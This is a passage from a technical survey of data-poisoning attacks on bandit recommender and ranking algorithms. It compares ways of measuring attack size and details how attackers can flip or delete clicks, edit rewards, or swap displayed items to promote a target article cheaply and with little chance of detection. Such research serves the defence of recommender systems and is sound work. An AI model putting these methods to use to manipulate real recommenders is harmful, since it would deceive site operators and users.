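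The square of the ratio is easier to interpret. Here it is 0.26² ≈ 0.068, so the sum of the squared edits was about 7% of the sum of the squared rewards. That percentage would match the share of records edited only if the average squared edit equaled the average squared reward.

The true share of edited records was probably well above 26%, because the optimiser edits every influential record of the arms it attacks. In the trial that Ma and colleagues describe in detail, it attacked three arms, each with roughly 200 of the 1,000 records, so it edited about 600.

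The edits were small, however. The settings of the simulation imply that a typical reward was about 0.34 in size, so the full list of rewards had a length of about 11. At the median ratio, the edits had a length of about 2.8, which is about 0.11 per record when spread over 600 records. The random noise in each reward had a standard deviation of 0.1. In a typical trial, the attacker therefore seems to have changed more than half the records, each by about as much as ordinary noise. This might be very hard to detect, but it's quite different from rewriting a quarter of the log.

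The same correction affects comparisons between papers. Liu and Shroff's ratios are all below 10%, compared with Ma and colleagues' 26%, but part of the gap comes from the lengths of the reward logs. Liu and Shroff's arms had average rewards between 0 and 1, and an algorithm that mostly picks the best arm collects rewards of about 0.8. A log of 1,000 such rewards has a length of about 26, compared with 11 in Ma and colleagues' simulation, where positive and negative rewards were about equally common. Against epsilon-greedy, a ratio of 10% therefore allows edits with a length of up to 2.6, nearly the same as the 2.8 behind Ma and colleagues' 26%. The ratio for UCB, below 2%, is still much lower after this adjustment.

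### Rare clicks, shifted rewards and tiny edits

Many sites get fewer clicks per display than Yahoo's front page did. In *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline*, Saito, Matsutani and colleagues (2020) published a log from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion shop that recommended 80 items. When the shop picked items at random, the click-through rate over 1,374,327 records was 0.35%. At that rate, 8,000 records contain 28 clicks, and 82 flips give a ratio of 1.71. A ratio above 1 cannot be a share, although the attacker would still have changed only 1.0% of the rows.

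The shop also ran Thompson sampling, which raised the click-through rate to 0.50%. The same 82 flips in a log of 8,000 Thompson sampling records would give a ratio of 1.43, so the attack would appear smaller only because the log contained more clicks.

When clicks are rare, a few false ones can greatly change an item's record without looking unusual. *Odds-Ratio Thompson Sampling* (2026) counts about three clicks per item per day in the first of the page's three positions, using the randomly displayed part of the ZOZOTOWN log. Two false clicks would raise that total by two thirds, to five, but an item that averages three clicks a day will get five or more on about 18% of days anyway. The paper also finds that the items' relative click rates changed within the week, so an item's past record is only a rough guide to what is normal.

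**A constant added to every reward.** Suppose the Yahoo page recorded 1 for an ignored display and 2 for a click, instead of 0 and 1. Every article's average would rise by 1, so a UCB algorithm that ignores contexts would make the same picks as before, and the 82 flips would have the same effect. But the length of the original rewards would rise from $\sqrt{251} \approx 15.8$ to about 93.6, so the poisoning effort ratio would fall from 0.572 to 0.097. The ratio for any other attack on this data would also fall by a factor of about six.

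This is a serious weakness in a measure meant for comparing different systems. Star ratings from 1 to 5, for example, never include a 0, so an attack on them tends to have a low ratio. One could fix this by subtracting the average reward from every original reward before calculating the length in the denominator. The ratio for the 82 flips would then be 0.58 with either way of recording clicks.

**Many tiny edits or a few large ones.** The 82 flips raised article 8's average reward by 0.205, if it had 400 displays. If the log accepted any number as a reward, the attacker could get the same result by adding 0.205 to all 400 records:

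| Measure | 82 flips | 400 edits of 0.205 |
|---|---|---|
| Records changed | 82 | 400 |
| Share of all rows | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| Summed absolute change | 82 | 82 |
| Euclidean length | 9.06 | 4.10 |
| Poisoning effort ratio | 0.572 | 0.259 |
| Largest single change | 1 | 0.205 |

The attack that uses tiny edits is less than half as large as the other attack by the poisoning effort ratio, but nearly five times as large by the number of records. The two are equal by summed absolute change. The algorithm's average depends only on the sum of the rewards, so raising it by a given amount takes the same minimum total change however the attacker distributes it.

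Ma and colleagues and Liu and Shroff both report the size of their edits in the same measure that their attacks minimize, which helps to explain why attacks on logs with unrestricted rewards seem small in this literature. An attacker who wanted to touch as few records as possible would choose different edits and do worse on this measure. Ma and colleagues note that the right norm (the rule for combining many changes into one size) depends on the application, and that their method works with any of them. Liu and Shroff say the same about the family

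$$\left(\sum_t |\epsilon_t|^p\right)^{1/p},$$

where $\epsilon_t$ is the change to the reward in round $t$. With $p=1$ this is the summed absolute change, with $p=2$ it is the Euclidean length, and as $p$ grows it approaches the largest single change. For the 82 flips, these are 82, 9.06 and 1.

### Counting edits and adding up their sizes

Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*, measure an attack in two ways. The number of attacks is the number of rounds in which the attacker changes the reward, and the amount of contamination is the sum of the absolute changes. They study rewards between 0 and 1, where no single change can exceed 1, so the amount of contamination can never exceed the number of attacks.

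Because an attack can change each record by at most 1, some theorems can be converted from one measure to the other. An attack that needs a total change of at least 50 must alter at least 50 records, and an attack that succeeds by altering at most 50 records makes a total change of at most 50. The reverse conversions fail because an attacker can make a total change of 50 by altering 5,000 records by 0.01 each. With clicks, every change is exactly 1, so the two measures are always equal.

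Neither measure counts the attacker's effort in intercepting rewards that don't need to be changed. One of Rangi and colleagues' attacks replaces the reward with 0 whenever the algorithm picks an arm other than the target. On a page with a 3.1% click-through rate, an attacker who did this for 1,000 displays would have to intercept all 1,000 rewards but would change only about 31, because the rest would already be 0.

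Robustness theorems often measure an attack by the sum of the absolute changes it makes to rewards. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2020) limits this sum over all rounds to $C$, the corruption level. Comparing an attack with such a limit requires the same sum, which for a click log is the number of flips. For other rewards, neither the poisoning effort ratio nor the share of edited rows is enough to calculate it.

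Statisticians use a similar pair of measures. *Minimax Statistical Estimation under Wasserstein Contamination* (2023) compares a limit on the probability that an observation has changed at all with a limit on the average size of the change. The first suits data in which a few records may be completely wrong, and the second suits data in which every observation shifts a little, as when hospitals use slightly different imaging methods. *Optimal Robust Estimation under Local and Global Corruptions* (2024) calls the first kind of corruption sparse and global and the second dense and local. *Robust Distribution Learning with Local and Global Adversarial Corruptions* (2024) studies attackers who can use both.

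In the Yahoo log, the share of changed records and the average change are both 82/8,000, or 1.0%. In the trial described above from Ma and colleagues' simulation, the attacker changed about 60% of the records, but the average change over the whole log was probably only about 0.05. A designer who planned for a small average change might cope with this attack, but one who planned for a small share of bad records would be unprepared.

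The usual remedy for a few very wrong records is to replace the average with something like a median, which extreme values hardly affect. This doesn't work directly for clicks, because every article on the page has a median reward of 0. An article that 3% of visitors click has a median of 0, and it would still be 0 after the 82 flips.

Zeng and colleagues argue that the number of injected records is closer to the real cost of fake interactions than the size of the changes to rewards. But an injected click raises the click-through rate less than a flipped one, because it also adds a display. Injecting 82 clicks for article 8 would bring its click-through rate to 19.6%, compared with 23.6% if the same number were flipped.

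### Choosing a measure

The right measure depends on what one wants to know. For the attack with 82 flips, and again assuming 400 displays of article 8:

| Question | Measure | Value |
|---|---|---|
| How many separate records must the attacker alter? | Number of flips | 82 |
| How likely is an auditor to find a false record by checking rows at random? | Share of all rows | 1.0% |
| How likely is the auditor to find one by checking only clicks? | Share of recorded clicks that are false | 25% |
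| How far does the article's click-through rate move? | Share of the article's rows | 20.5 percentage points |
| Could the change be luck? | Rise in standard deviations | 23.5 |
| Is the attack within the limit in a robustness theorem? | Summed absolute change | 82 |
| Would any single edited reward look abnormal? | Largest single change | 1, the same as a genuine click |
| How large are the edits compared with the original rewards, if large changes count more? | Poisoning effort ratio | 0.572 |

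The share of all rows is the figure most likely to make an attack sound harmless, and it shrinks as the log includes more unrelated data. If the page had 200 articles and 80,000 visits, the same 82 flips on the same 400 displays would be 0.1% of the rows. In the public Yahoo log, which has 45,811,883 events, they would be about 0.0002%. Article 8's average would change by the same amount in each case.

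An auditor who checks rows at random would need to check about 97, on average, to find the first false one. Since the attacker only added clicks, an auditor who checks only clicks would need to check about four. That is practical only if the auditor can independently tell false clicks from real ones, for example by using the web server's original request logs.

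## Why a continuing attack can become cheap per round

An attacker who rewrites a log once has to outweigh all the data already in it. Jun and colleagues instead study an attacker who edits rewards in transit, one round at a time. They prove that over $T$ rounds the sum of the absolute changes can grow as slowly as $\log T$ while the target article is shown in almost every round, so the average change per round shrinks towards zero.

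### Lowering the rivals' rewards

The simplest version assumes that the attacker knows every article's expected reward. Jun and colleagues call it the oracle attack. Whenever the algorithm picks an article $i$ other than the target $K$, the attacker subtracts

$$\Delta_i^{\xi} = \max(\mu_i - \mu_K + \xi,\ 0)$$

from the reward, where $\mu_i$ is the article's expected reward and $\xi$ is a margin. The attacker never touches the target's own rewards. If a rival's expected reward is 0.5, the target's is 0.4 and the margin is 0.1, the attacker subtracts 0.2 each time, and the rival appears to earn 0.3.

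The algorithm now faces an ordinary bandit problem in which the target is the best arm, so a good algorithm learns to pick it. Suppose its regret on the edited rewards is at most $C\log T$. Each pick of a rival adds at least $\xi$ to that regret, so if $N_i(T)$ is the number of times the algorithm picks article $i$,

$$\xi \sum_{i\neq K} N_i(T) \le C\log T.$$

The attacker edits a reward only when the algorithm picks a rival, so the total editing is at most the largest $\Delta_i^{\xi}$ times $(C/\xi)\log T$.

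The same reasoning applies to slower learners, so if the regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$, the editing does too. An efficient learner helps the attacker because it quickly stops recommending articles that look bad, which leaves fewer rewards to change.

### Why raising the target costs more

The attacker could instead raise the target's rewards. Jun and colleagues reject this method because a successful attack makes the algorithm pick the target in nearly every round, and the attacker would have to edit the reward each time.

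Suppose that a page has two articles, the rival's expected reward is 0.1 higher than the target's, and the noise parameter $\sigma$ is 0.1. The attacker shifts rewards by 0.2, which gives the target an apparent lead of 0.1. A UCB algorithm returns to the rival only while the rival's bonus, $3\sigma\sqrt{\log T/N}$, is larger than that lead. It therefore picks the rival at most about $9\sigma^2\log T/0.1^2 = 9\log T$ times:

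| | 10,000 rounds | 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Picks of the rival | 83 | 124 |
| Total editing if the attacker lowers the rival | 16.6 | 24.9 |
| Average per round | 0.0017 | 0.000025 |
| Total editing if the attacker raises the target | 1,983 | 199,975 |
| Average per round | 0.198 | 0.200 |

With 100 times as many rounds, lowering the rival costs half as much again, while raising the target costs about 100 times as much. (The formula ignores the target's own bonus, so the true numbers of rival picks are slightly lower.)

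In the Yahoo test, by contrast, the attacker only added clicks to the target article. That worked because the log was finite and the attacker had to win just one update.

### Attacks that estimate the gaps

A real attacker doesn't know the expected rewards. Against epsilon-greedy, Jun and colleagues' attacker waits until the algorithm picks a rival, and then lowers the reward just enough to keep the rival's average at least $2\beta(N_K)$ below the target's. Here $N_K$ is the number of times the algorithm has picked the target, and

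$$\beta(N) = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{N}\log\frac{\pi^2KN^2}{3\delta}}$$

is an error limit for an average of $N$ rewards. With probability at least $1-\delta$, all the articles' genuine averages stay within this distance of their true values in every round. The margin keeps the target ahead even if its early rewards happened to be unusually high.

If the algorithm explores with probability $cK/t$ in round $t$, for some constant $c$, the total editing is

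$$\hat{O}\Big(\sum_{i}\Delta_i\,\log T + \sigma K\sqrt{\log T}\Big).$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the amount by which article $i$'s expected reward exceeds the target's, or zero if it doesn't, and $K$ is the number of articles. The $\hat{O}$ notation omits constant factors and terms as small as $\log\log T$.

The $\log T$ comes from the exploration rule. The attacker can't prevent random picks, and must edit the feedback from each random pick of a better article by about $\Delta_i$ on average to keep that article's estimate down. Over a million rounds, exploring with probability $1/t$ produces about 14 random picks. A rate of $1/\sqrt{t}$, which Garcelon and colleagues use in their experiments, produces about 2,000. A constant rate of 33%, as at MSN, produces 330,000. At that constant rate, the total size of the edits grows in proportion to $T$, and the target article never gets close to all the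 visits.

Against UCB, the attacker pushes each rival's average down by a further distance $\Delta_0$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the number of times the algorithm picks any one rival is then no more than

$$2+\frac{9\sigma^2\log T}{\Delta_0^2}.$$

UCB picks the target in all the other rounds. The fraction arises for the same reason as in the two-article example, which is that UCB returns to a rival only when the bonus exceeds $\Delta_0$. If $\Delta_0$ is about as large as $\sigma$, the total editing is $\hat{O}(\sum_i\Delta_i\log T+\sigma K\log T)$.

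### One very large edit

Jun and colleagues tested both attacks in simulations with two arms and normally distributed rewards. In the epsilon-greedy test, the gap and $\sigma$ were both 0.1 and the exploration probability was $1/t$. The algorithm picked the target in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds under attack, compared with 6 without it. The six exceptions under attack are close to the minimum, because this algorithm picks each arm once at the start and about four times at random in 10,000 rounds, whatever its observed rewards.

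In the UCB test, the attack made the algorithm pick the target in all but 2 of 10 million rounds, compared with only 156 rounds without the attack. The algorithm picked the rival in the other two rounds. One of those was an opening pick, and the attacker doesn't edit rewards from opening picks, so a single edited reward kept the algorithm away from the rival for the rest of the run.

That edit must have been very large. Jun and colleagues don't state the gap for this run, but the UCB formula gives about 156 picks if the gap and $\sigma$ were again 0.1. After 10 million rounds, the bonus of an arm with two picks is $0.3\sqrt{16.1/2}\approx 0.85$, so the rival's average had to be at least 0.85 below the target's. Its unedited average would have been about 0.1 above the target's. To lower an average of two rewards by 0.95, the attacker had to subtract about 1.9 from one of them, which is 19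 times the standard deviation of the noise.

An edit of 1.9 is almost nothing when averaged over 10 million rounds, but a simple check for implausible rewards would catch it, and a click log could not record it. Jun and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs don't limit the size of an edit, and that bounded or discrete rewards need a separate analysis.

### What "sublinear" leaves out

Even when the total false feedback grows sublinearly, the average per round can take a long time to become small. For example, $T^{0.99}$ is sublinear, but at a million rounds it is still about 871,000, or 0.87 per round.

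A logarithmic limit can still have a large constant. In the two-article example, using $\sigma=1/2$, the safe choice for clicks, multiplies the limit on the rival's picks by 25, to $225\log T$. With 19 rivals, each 0.1 better than the target, the combined limit after 10,000 rounds is about 39,000 picks, which is uninformative because it exceeds the number of rounds. After a million rounds, the limit is about 59,000 picks, or 5.9% of all visits, with total editing of up to 11,800.

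The edits are also concentrated early in the attack, which the average per round doesn't show. UCB tries the rival most often at the beginning, when it has little data. In the original example with $\sigma=0.1$, about two thirds of the edits in the million-round attack fall within the first 10,000 rounds, where the average edit per round is about 67 times higher than over the whole attack. An operator who examines the first day of a new recommender is therefore much more likely to notice the edits than one who samples rounds from the whole year.

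### The least editing that works

An attacker can reduce the total by making fewer, larger edits. In the same example, over a million rounds, the attacker could choose among these:

| Apparent lead of the target | Edited rewards | Size of each edit | Total editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 124 | 0.2 | 24.9 |
| 0.3 | 14 | 0.4 | 5.5 |
| 1.12 | 1 | 1.22 | 1.22 |

In *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020), an attacker who knows $T$ can succeed by editing each rival's feedback only once, when the algorithm first tries it, to push the rival's average slightly more than $3\sigma\sqrt{\log T}$ below the target's. With high probability, UCB never picks that rival again, and the total change to the feedback is of order $K\sigma\sqrt{\log T}$. An attacker who doesn't know $T$ can increase this distance by 10% each time the algorithm returns to a rival. The algorithm then picks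 each rival at most 12 times in 10,000 rounds, 14 times in a million and 18 times in a trillion.

Zuo also proves that no attack can do much better. Suppose that UCB has picked the rival $N$ times. The attacker must make up for both the gap $\Delta$ and the rival's bonus, and must do so in an average of $N$ rewards. This costs roughly

$$N\left(\Delta+3\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log T}{N}}\right) = N\Delta+3\sigma\sqrt{N\log T},$$

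which is smallest when $N=1$. The formal lower bound for two arms is of order $\Delta+\sigma\sqrt{\log T}$, and it matches the cost of Zuo's attack except for factors of order $\log\log T$.

For epsilon-greedy with exploration proportional to $1/t$, the lower bound is of order $\Delta\log T$. The attacker can't reduce the number of rival picks below about $\log T$, because the algorithm explores at random. Jun and colleagues' attack on epsilon-greedy is therefore already close to the best possible. Zuo concludes that UCB may be the easiest of the popular algorithms to exploit. Zuo shows that an attacker can also steer Thompson sampling with editing of order $\sqrt{\log T}$, and the later version, *Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (Zuo, 2024), adds matching lower bounds.

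These lower bounds offer little protection in practice. The total change to the rewards must keep growing, but $\sqrt{\log T}$ rises by only 41% between a million rounds and a trillion. The bounds also apply only to the total. If an operator can detect a single absurd reward, the large size of individual changes helps much more than growth in their total.

### When the attacker doesn't know the algorithm

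Liu and Shroff design an online attack that doesn't depend on the learner's rule. The attacker keeps a private record of the genuine rewards and uses it to calculate the largest plausible gap between each rival and the target. This is the difference between their averages plus the error limit $\beta$ for each. Whenever the algorithm picks a rival, the attacker subtracts that amount. Liu and Shroff state that the total editing is at most of order

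$$\sum_{a\neq a^*}\big(\Delta_a+4\beta(1)\big)\log T$$

for any algorithm with logarithmic regret, where $a^*$ is the target.

The constant matters a great deal here. With two arms, $\sigma=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, $4\beta(1)$ is 1.25, more than 12 times a gap of 0.1. The actual amount of false feedback should be smaller, because $\beta$ shrinks as the attacker collects data. In Liu and Shroff's simulations of 100,000 rounds, the general attack used slightly more false feedback than Jun and colleagues' attack on epsilon-greedy, but much more than their attack on UCB.

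Garcelon and colleagues point out a gap in the argument. As the attacker's estimates improve, the size of the edits changes, so the average rewards the algorithm receives drift. A guarantee of low regret for stable averages may not hold when they drift. Their own attack avoids this problem by replacing every rival's reward with random noise centred on zero. This keeps the edited averages stable, so the guarantee applies as long as the target's expected reward is positive. The edits must be larger, however, because each one removes the rival's whole expected reward instead of just its lead over the target. The objection concerns the proof more than the attack itself, since standard algorithms in their experiments still learned to pick the target when the edits drifted.

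Ma and Zhou (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits*, study algorithms built for rewards that follow no fixed distribution. These algorithms already have guarantees for drifting rewards, so the same objection doesn't arise. Losses range from 0 to 1, where lower is better, and the attacker keeps every edited loss within that range. The attacker needs to know only how fast the learner's regret grows, written as $T^{\alpha}$ with $1/2 \le \alpha < 1$.

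The attacker raises every rival's loss to 1. If the target's loss is always at least $\rho$ below 1, the total editing is at most $MT^{\alpha}/\rho$, where $M$ is a constant that depends on the algorithm. If the target's loss can also reach 1, the rivals only tie with it when it does, so the attacker must also lower the target's loss to at most $1-t^{-(1-\alpha)/2}$ in round $t$. The total editing then grows like $T^{(1+\alpha)/2}$. For Exp3, a standard algorithm of this type that picks arms at random with changing probabilities, $\alpha$ is 1/2, so the two rates are $T^{1/2}$ and $T^{3/4}$.

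Ma and Zhou tested both attacks on Exp3 with two arms. The rival's genuine loss was always 0:

| Rounds | Total editing, target's loss 0.5 | Per round | Total editing, target's loss 1 | Per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 185 | 0.19 | 420 | 0.42 |
| 10,000 | 872 | 0.09 | 2,840 | 0.28 |
| 100,000 | 3,670 | 0.04 | 18,500 | 0.19 |
| 1,000,000 | 14,500 | 0.01 | 114,000 | 0.11 |

The attack on the target with loss 1 is sublinear by summed change, but it is as large as possible by number of edited records, because the attacker edited all million rewards. Each pick of the rival required an edit from 0 to 1, and each pick of the target required a small reduction from 1. This case also shows a limit of the argument against raising the target. That argument assumes that the attacker adds a fixed amount each time, but the total can be sublinear if the amounts shrink over time.

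Ma and Zhou prove that an attack designed to work against every algorithm with regret of order $T^{\alpha}$ must change the losses by a total of at least order $T^{\alpha}$ against some of them. Their own attack matches this lower bound when the target's loss stays below 1 by a fixed amount. Whether an attacker could improve on $T^{(1+\alpha)/2}$ in the harder case, where there is no such gap, is an open question.

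### Recommenders that use visitor data

Garcelon and colleagues apply the noise attack to linear contextual bandits, aiming to show the target article to nearly every type of visitor. In their abstract, they describe the amount of false feedback needed as logarithmic, but their bound on how often LinUCB picks other articles grows with the square of $d\log T$, where $d$ is the number of entries in each context and $T$ is the number of rounds. With six entries, as on the Yahoo page, that square is about 6,900 at a million rounds, not counting the bound's other constants.

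The attacks ran for a million rounds on simulated data and on two public data sets, MovieLens (film ratings) and Jester (joke ratings). On the public data, the attacked algorithms picked the target in more than 94% of rounds on average. The lowest result was 77%, for a contextual version of Thompson sampling.

In this model every article has its own weights, so an attacker can make a rival look worse without changing the estimate for the target. Attacks that need little false feedback per round do not work on every kind of learner. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) studies linear Markov decision processes, in which an action also affects the situations the learner faces later. It gives an optimization problem that tests whether an attacker can succeed with a total amount of false feedback that grows more slowly than the number of rounds, and proves that in some environments this is impossible.

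### Swapping articles instead of editing rewards

An attacker who can change which article the visitor sees, but not the reward, can produce a similar effect. In Liu and Lai's *Efficient Action Poisoning Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* (2021), whenever the algorithm picks a non-target article, the attacker shows the visitor either the target or the worst article, chosen at random. If visitors click the target 4% of the time and the worst article 1% of the time, showing the target in two thirds of these rounds gives every non-target article an apparent click-through rate of 3%. The target then looks best to the algorithm, even though every click it records is genuine.

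Liu and Lai count the rounds in which the attacker swaps an article, and prove that an attack on LinUCB needs on the order of $\log^3T$ swaps. They also call this logarithmic, but at a million rounds $\log^3T$ is about 2,600, compared with 14 for $\log T$. The attack requires a target that is better than the worst article for every type of visitor. Otherwise the attacker may have to swap in a better article when the system chooses the target, and the number of swaps can grow in proportion to $T$, for the same reason that raising the target's rewards takes so much false feedback.

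### What happens if the attacker loses access

All these attackers can intervene in any round. Liu and Lai imagine an attacker who intercepts data packets in a distributed network. Garcelon and colleagues question their own premise, writing that such an attack "may be hardly feasible in practice" because authentication and encryption usually protect these channels. In *Beyond Reward Suppression*, Zeng and colleagues likewise think many attackers would find it difficult or impossible to keep their access for as long as the recommender runs. An insider at the point where the system joins clicks to decisions is more plausible than an outsider on the network, but must stay undetected for as long as the attack runs.

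The steady attack needs few edits only if the attacker is present whenever the algorithm tries a rival. Suppose the attacker in the two-article example leaves after a million rounds. The rival then has 124 records, with an average 0.1 below the target's and a bonus of about 0.1, so the algorithm is close to trying it again. When it does, a typical genuine reward raises the rival's average by more than the bonus falls, which makes another pick likely. About 124 genuine rewards would erase the deficit, so the effect of a million rounds of successful attack could disappear within a few hundred visits.

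With other combinations of attack and algorithm, the damage lasts longer. An attacker can make one huge edit to a reward against UCB and leave immediately, if the system accepts a reward that extreme. An epsilon-greedy algorithm that explores with probability $1/t$ has almost stopped exploring after a million rounds. With two articles, it would try the rival at random only about once in the next 6.4 million rounds, so the damage could continue long after the attacker leaves.

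An attacker who can intercept only a random half of the rival's rewards must subtract twice as much from each one to shift the average by the same amount. The total subtracted stays about the same, but each edit is twice as large and easier to notice.

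## Attacks limited to clicks, and learners that cannot be steered cheaply

Most attacks in the previous section can subtract any number from a reward. In a click log, an attacker can lower a reward only by turning a click into a non-click, which subtracts exactly 1. An ignored display already has the lowest possible reward. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Click Feedback*, point out that Jun and colleagues' proof fails for click feedback. The proof relies on edits of a calculated size, which may be a fraction or a number above 1.

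### How many flips replace one edit of 5

Suppose an attacker wants to keep a rival's click-through rate below a limit that depends on the target's record. The rival has 50 recorded clicks from 1,000 displays. Visitors then ignore the target for a run of displays, and the limit falls from 5% to 4.5%, so the rival has five clicks too many. Jun and colleagues' method would subtract about 5 from the rival's next reward, but an attacker limited to clicks can only delete new clicks as they arrive. If 6% of visitors click the rival, the attacker must delete about seven clicks over the next 111 or so displays to bring the rival's recorded rate down to 4.5%.

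With a new article, the attacker needs far more flips. The one-edit attack on UCB from the previous section (by a different Zuo) pushes a rival's average far below zero the first time the page displays it. On a page with two articles and 70,000 visits, with $\sigma=1/2$, this takes an edit of about 5. An average of clicks cannot fall below zero, so UCB keeps returning to the rival until the rival's bonus alone is smaller than the target's average plus bonus. If the rival's genuine click rate is 6% and the target's is 4%, UCB displays the rival about 7,000 times even when the attacker deletes every click on it, so the attacker needs about 420 flips to match the one-edit attack.

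On a page with 19 such rivals, the rivals would still get about 27% of the first million displays even if the attacker deleted all their clicks. The attacker would have deleted about 16,400 clicks by then.

Rangi and colleagues prove that an attack on UCB needs larger total edits when rewards are bounded. If rewards stay between 0 and 1, UCB eventually picks every arm at least $\log(t/2)$ times by round $t$, whatever the attacker does. An attacker whose total edits grow more slowly than $\log T$ therefore cannot cause regret proportional to $T$. With unrestricted rewards, growth of $\sqrt{\log T}$ was enough. However, the guaranteed number of picks is very small. With 20 articles, the bound applies only after about 3.2 million visits, when each article is guaranteed 14 displays.

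Against UCB, the attack that sets every rival's reward to 0 needs an amount of false feedback at most of order $(K-1)\log T/\mu^2$, where $K$ is the number of arms and $\mu$ is the target's expected reward. Halving the target's click-through rate therefore quadruples the bound.

### Deleting clicks only when necessary

Zuo and colleagues' attacker gives each rival an allowance of clicks. If the page has displayed rival $a$ $N_a$ times, the allowance is

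$$N_a\,\max\big(\hat\mu_{\text{target}}-2\beta(N_{\text{target}})-\Delta_0,\ 0\big).$$

Here $\hat\mu_{\text{target}}$ is the target's average, $\beta$ is the error limit from the previous section with $\sigma=1/2$, and $\Delta_0$ is a margin that the attacker chooses. The attacker deletes any new click that would take the rival over its allowance.

The allowance can also shrink, as in the example with five clicks too many. The attacker then goes back to the last estimate of the target at which the rival was within its allowance, and uses that until the rival can meet the current one. Zuo and colleagues call this conservative estimation. They prove that the rule never requires anything except keeping or deleting the newest click. With high probability, UCB then picks each rival at most $1+3\log T/\Delta_0^2$ times, and for large $T$ the number of deleted clicks is at most of order

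$$\log T\sum_a\frac{\Delta_a+\Delta_0}{\Delta_0^2},$$

where $\Delta_a$ is the rival's genuine lead over the target. They write that no lower bound on attack cost was known even for ordinary bandits. Rangi and colleagues' 2022 version had already given one, and it shows that growth of order $\log T$ is the best possible against UCB.

The theorem sets no upper limit on $\Delta_0$, but it can't hold if $\Delta_0$ is larger than the target's click-through rate, because the rival's recorded rate would have to be negative. Its limit on how often rivals are displayed is therefore weak when clicks are rare. For a target with a 4% click-through rate and a margin of 0.02, the limit is about 104,000 displays per rival in a million visits. With 20 articles, the rivals' combined limit is larger than the number of visits.

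Zuo and colleagues tested the attack for 10,000 rounds on two arms, with a margin of 0.1. The rival arm had a click-through rate of 85%, and the target's ranged from 3% to 15%. For targets below 10%, the allowance is zero, so the attacker deletes every click on the rival. If the attacker deletes every click, the UCB formula implies that the rival still gets about 2,900 displays when the target's rate is 3%, which requires about 2,500 deletions. When the target's rate is 15%, the rival gets only about 535 displays, and the attacker deletes about 455 clicks.

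### Ranked lists

Shops and search engines usually show a ranked list of $m$ items chosen from a larger set of $K$. The algorithm then learns less from a non-click, because the visitor may never have looked at the item. Researchers use a click model to describe how visitors look at and click on items in the list.

In the **position-based model**, a visitor looks at position $k$ with probability $\kappa_k$ and, if they look, clicks the item $a$ shown there with probability $\mu_a$. The item's click-through rate in that position is therefore $\kappa_k\mu_a$. If 10% of the visitors who look at an item click it, its click-through rate is 10% in a position that everyone looks at and 2% in a position that one visitor in five looks at.

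In the **cascade model**, the visitor reads from the top, clicks the first attractive item and stops. Each list gets at most one click, and the algorithm learns nothing about the items below the clicked one.

For both models, Zuo and colleagues' attacker protects the target and $m-1$ randomly chosen companions, which can fill the rest of the list. It deletes clicks only on items outside this group, using the same allowance rule. If it protected only the target, every list would contain other items whose clicks needed deleting, and the number of deletions would grow in proportion to $T$.

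In the cascade model, if the attacker only deletes a click, the algorithm treats the visitor as having read the whole list and rejected everything, including any protected items further down. The attacker therefore moves the click to the next protected item below, if there is one. Zuo and colleagues add up all changes to click records, so moving a click counts as 2. *Online Learning to Rank under Corruption* (2025) counts only the largest change to any item in each round, so the same move counts as 1.

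Zuo and colleagues attacked UCB algorithms designed for each model, over 100,000 rounds. They compared their attack with a simpler one that deletes every possible click outside a protected group:

| Click model | Data | Items | List length | Saving over the simpler attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position-based | Simulated | 16 | 8 | 50% |
| Position-based | MovieLens | 100 | 10 | 40% |
| Cascade | Simulated | 16 | 8 | about 30% |
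| Cascade | MovieLens | 100 | 10 | more than 50% |

Both attacks promoted the target about equally well. An attack that protected only the target failed, even though its cost grew linearly.

The theorems again say little about experiments of this size. For the position-based model, the number of rounds without the target is at most

$$(K-m)\,\frac{1+\epsilon}{2\kappa_m^2\Delta_0^2}\log T,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a parameter of the algorithm, set to 0.1 in the tests. With 100 items, ten positions and a margin of 0.1, this allows about 57,000 of the 100,000 rounds even if visitors look at every position. If they look at the last position half the time, the limit is four times as high and exceeds the number of rounds.

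For the cascade model, the corresponding limit is divided by the product of the $m-1$ highest attraction probabilities. If each of these probabilities is 50% in a list of ten, the product is about 0.002, and the limit for a single rival is about 7 million rounds. The limit on the number of changed clicks doesn't contain this factor, because the attacker only needs to act when a visitor clicks an unprotected item.

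Zuo and colleagues also describe an attack for other ranking algorithms and click models. If visitors click a rival 6% of the time and the target 4%, deleting a random third of the rival's clicks makes their click rates look equal. The attacker estimates the required fraction and deletes slightly more to allow for error. As the estimates improve, the rival's apparent disadvantage shrinks towards zero, so Garcelon and colleagues' objection about drifting averages also seems to apply here.

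### Poisoning a ranking algorithm and then leaving

*Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Stochastic Click Models* (Wang, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2023) sets a harder goal than Zuo and colleagues, who only require the target to appear somewhere in the list. Here it must appear first. The paper studies general click models, including the position-based model, and describes two attacks.

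The first attack, like Liu and Lai's, changes what the visitor sees without altering the clicks. The attacker uploads $2m-1$ items that are less attractive than everything else on the site. Whenever the algorithm picks an item other than the target or one of $m-1$ chosen companions, the attacker replaces it with one of the worst uploaded items. The clicks are genuine, so they always fit the click model, even if the attacker doesn't know the model. The size of the attack is the number of positions replaced. Malware in visitors' browsers could make these replacements, but it would have to run on most visitors' computers.

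In the second attack, called attack-then-quit, the attacker reports a click on the target whenever it appears in the list, deletes all other clicks, and later stops. The attack works against BatchRank and TopRank because both algorithms permanently place one item above another once they have enough evidence, so genuine clicks that arrive afterwards can't reverse the decision.

For BatchRank, the attack lasts $16K\log T$ rounds. With 50 items and 100,000 rounds, that is about 9,200 rounds, or 9% of the total. With five positions, the attacker changes at most 46,000 click records. Both attacks succeeded in simulations with 50 items and five positions. When visitors followed the position-based model, the list attack made TopRank treat the target as the best item in about 500 rounds, but needed around 60,000 to do the same to BatchRank.

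### Attacks that ignore the algorithm's picks

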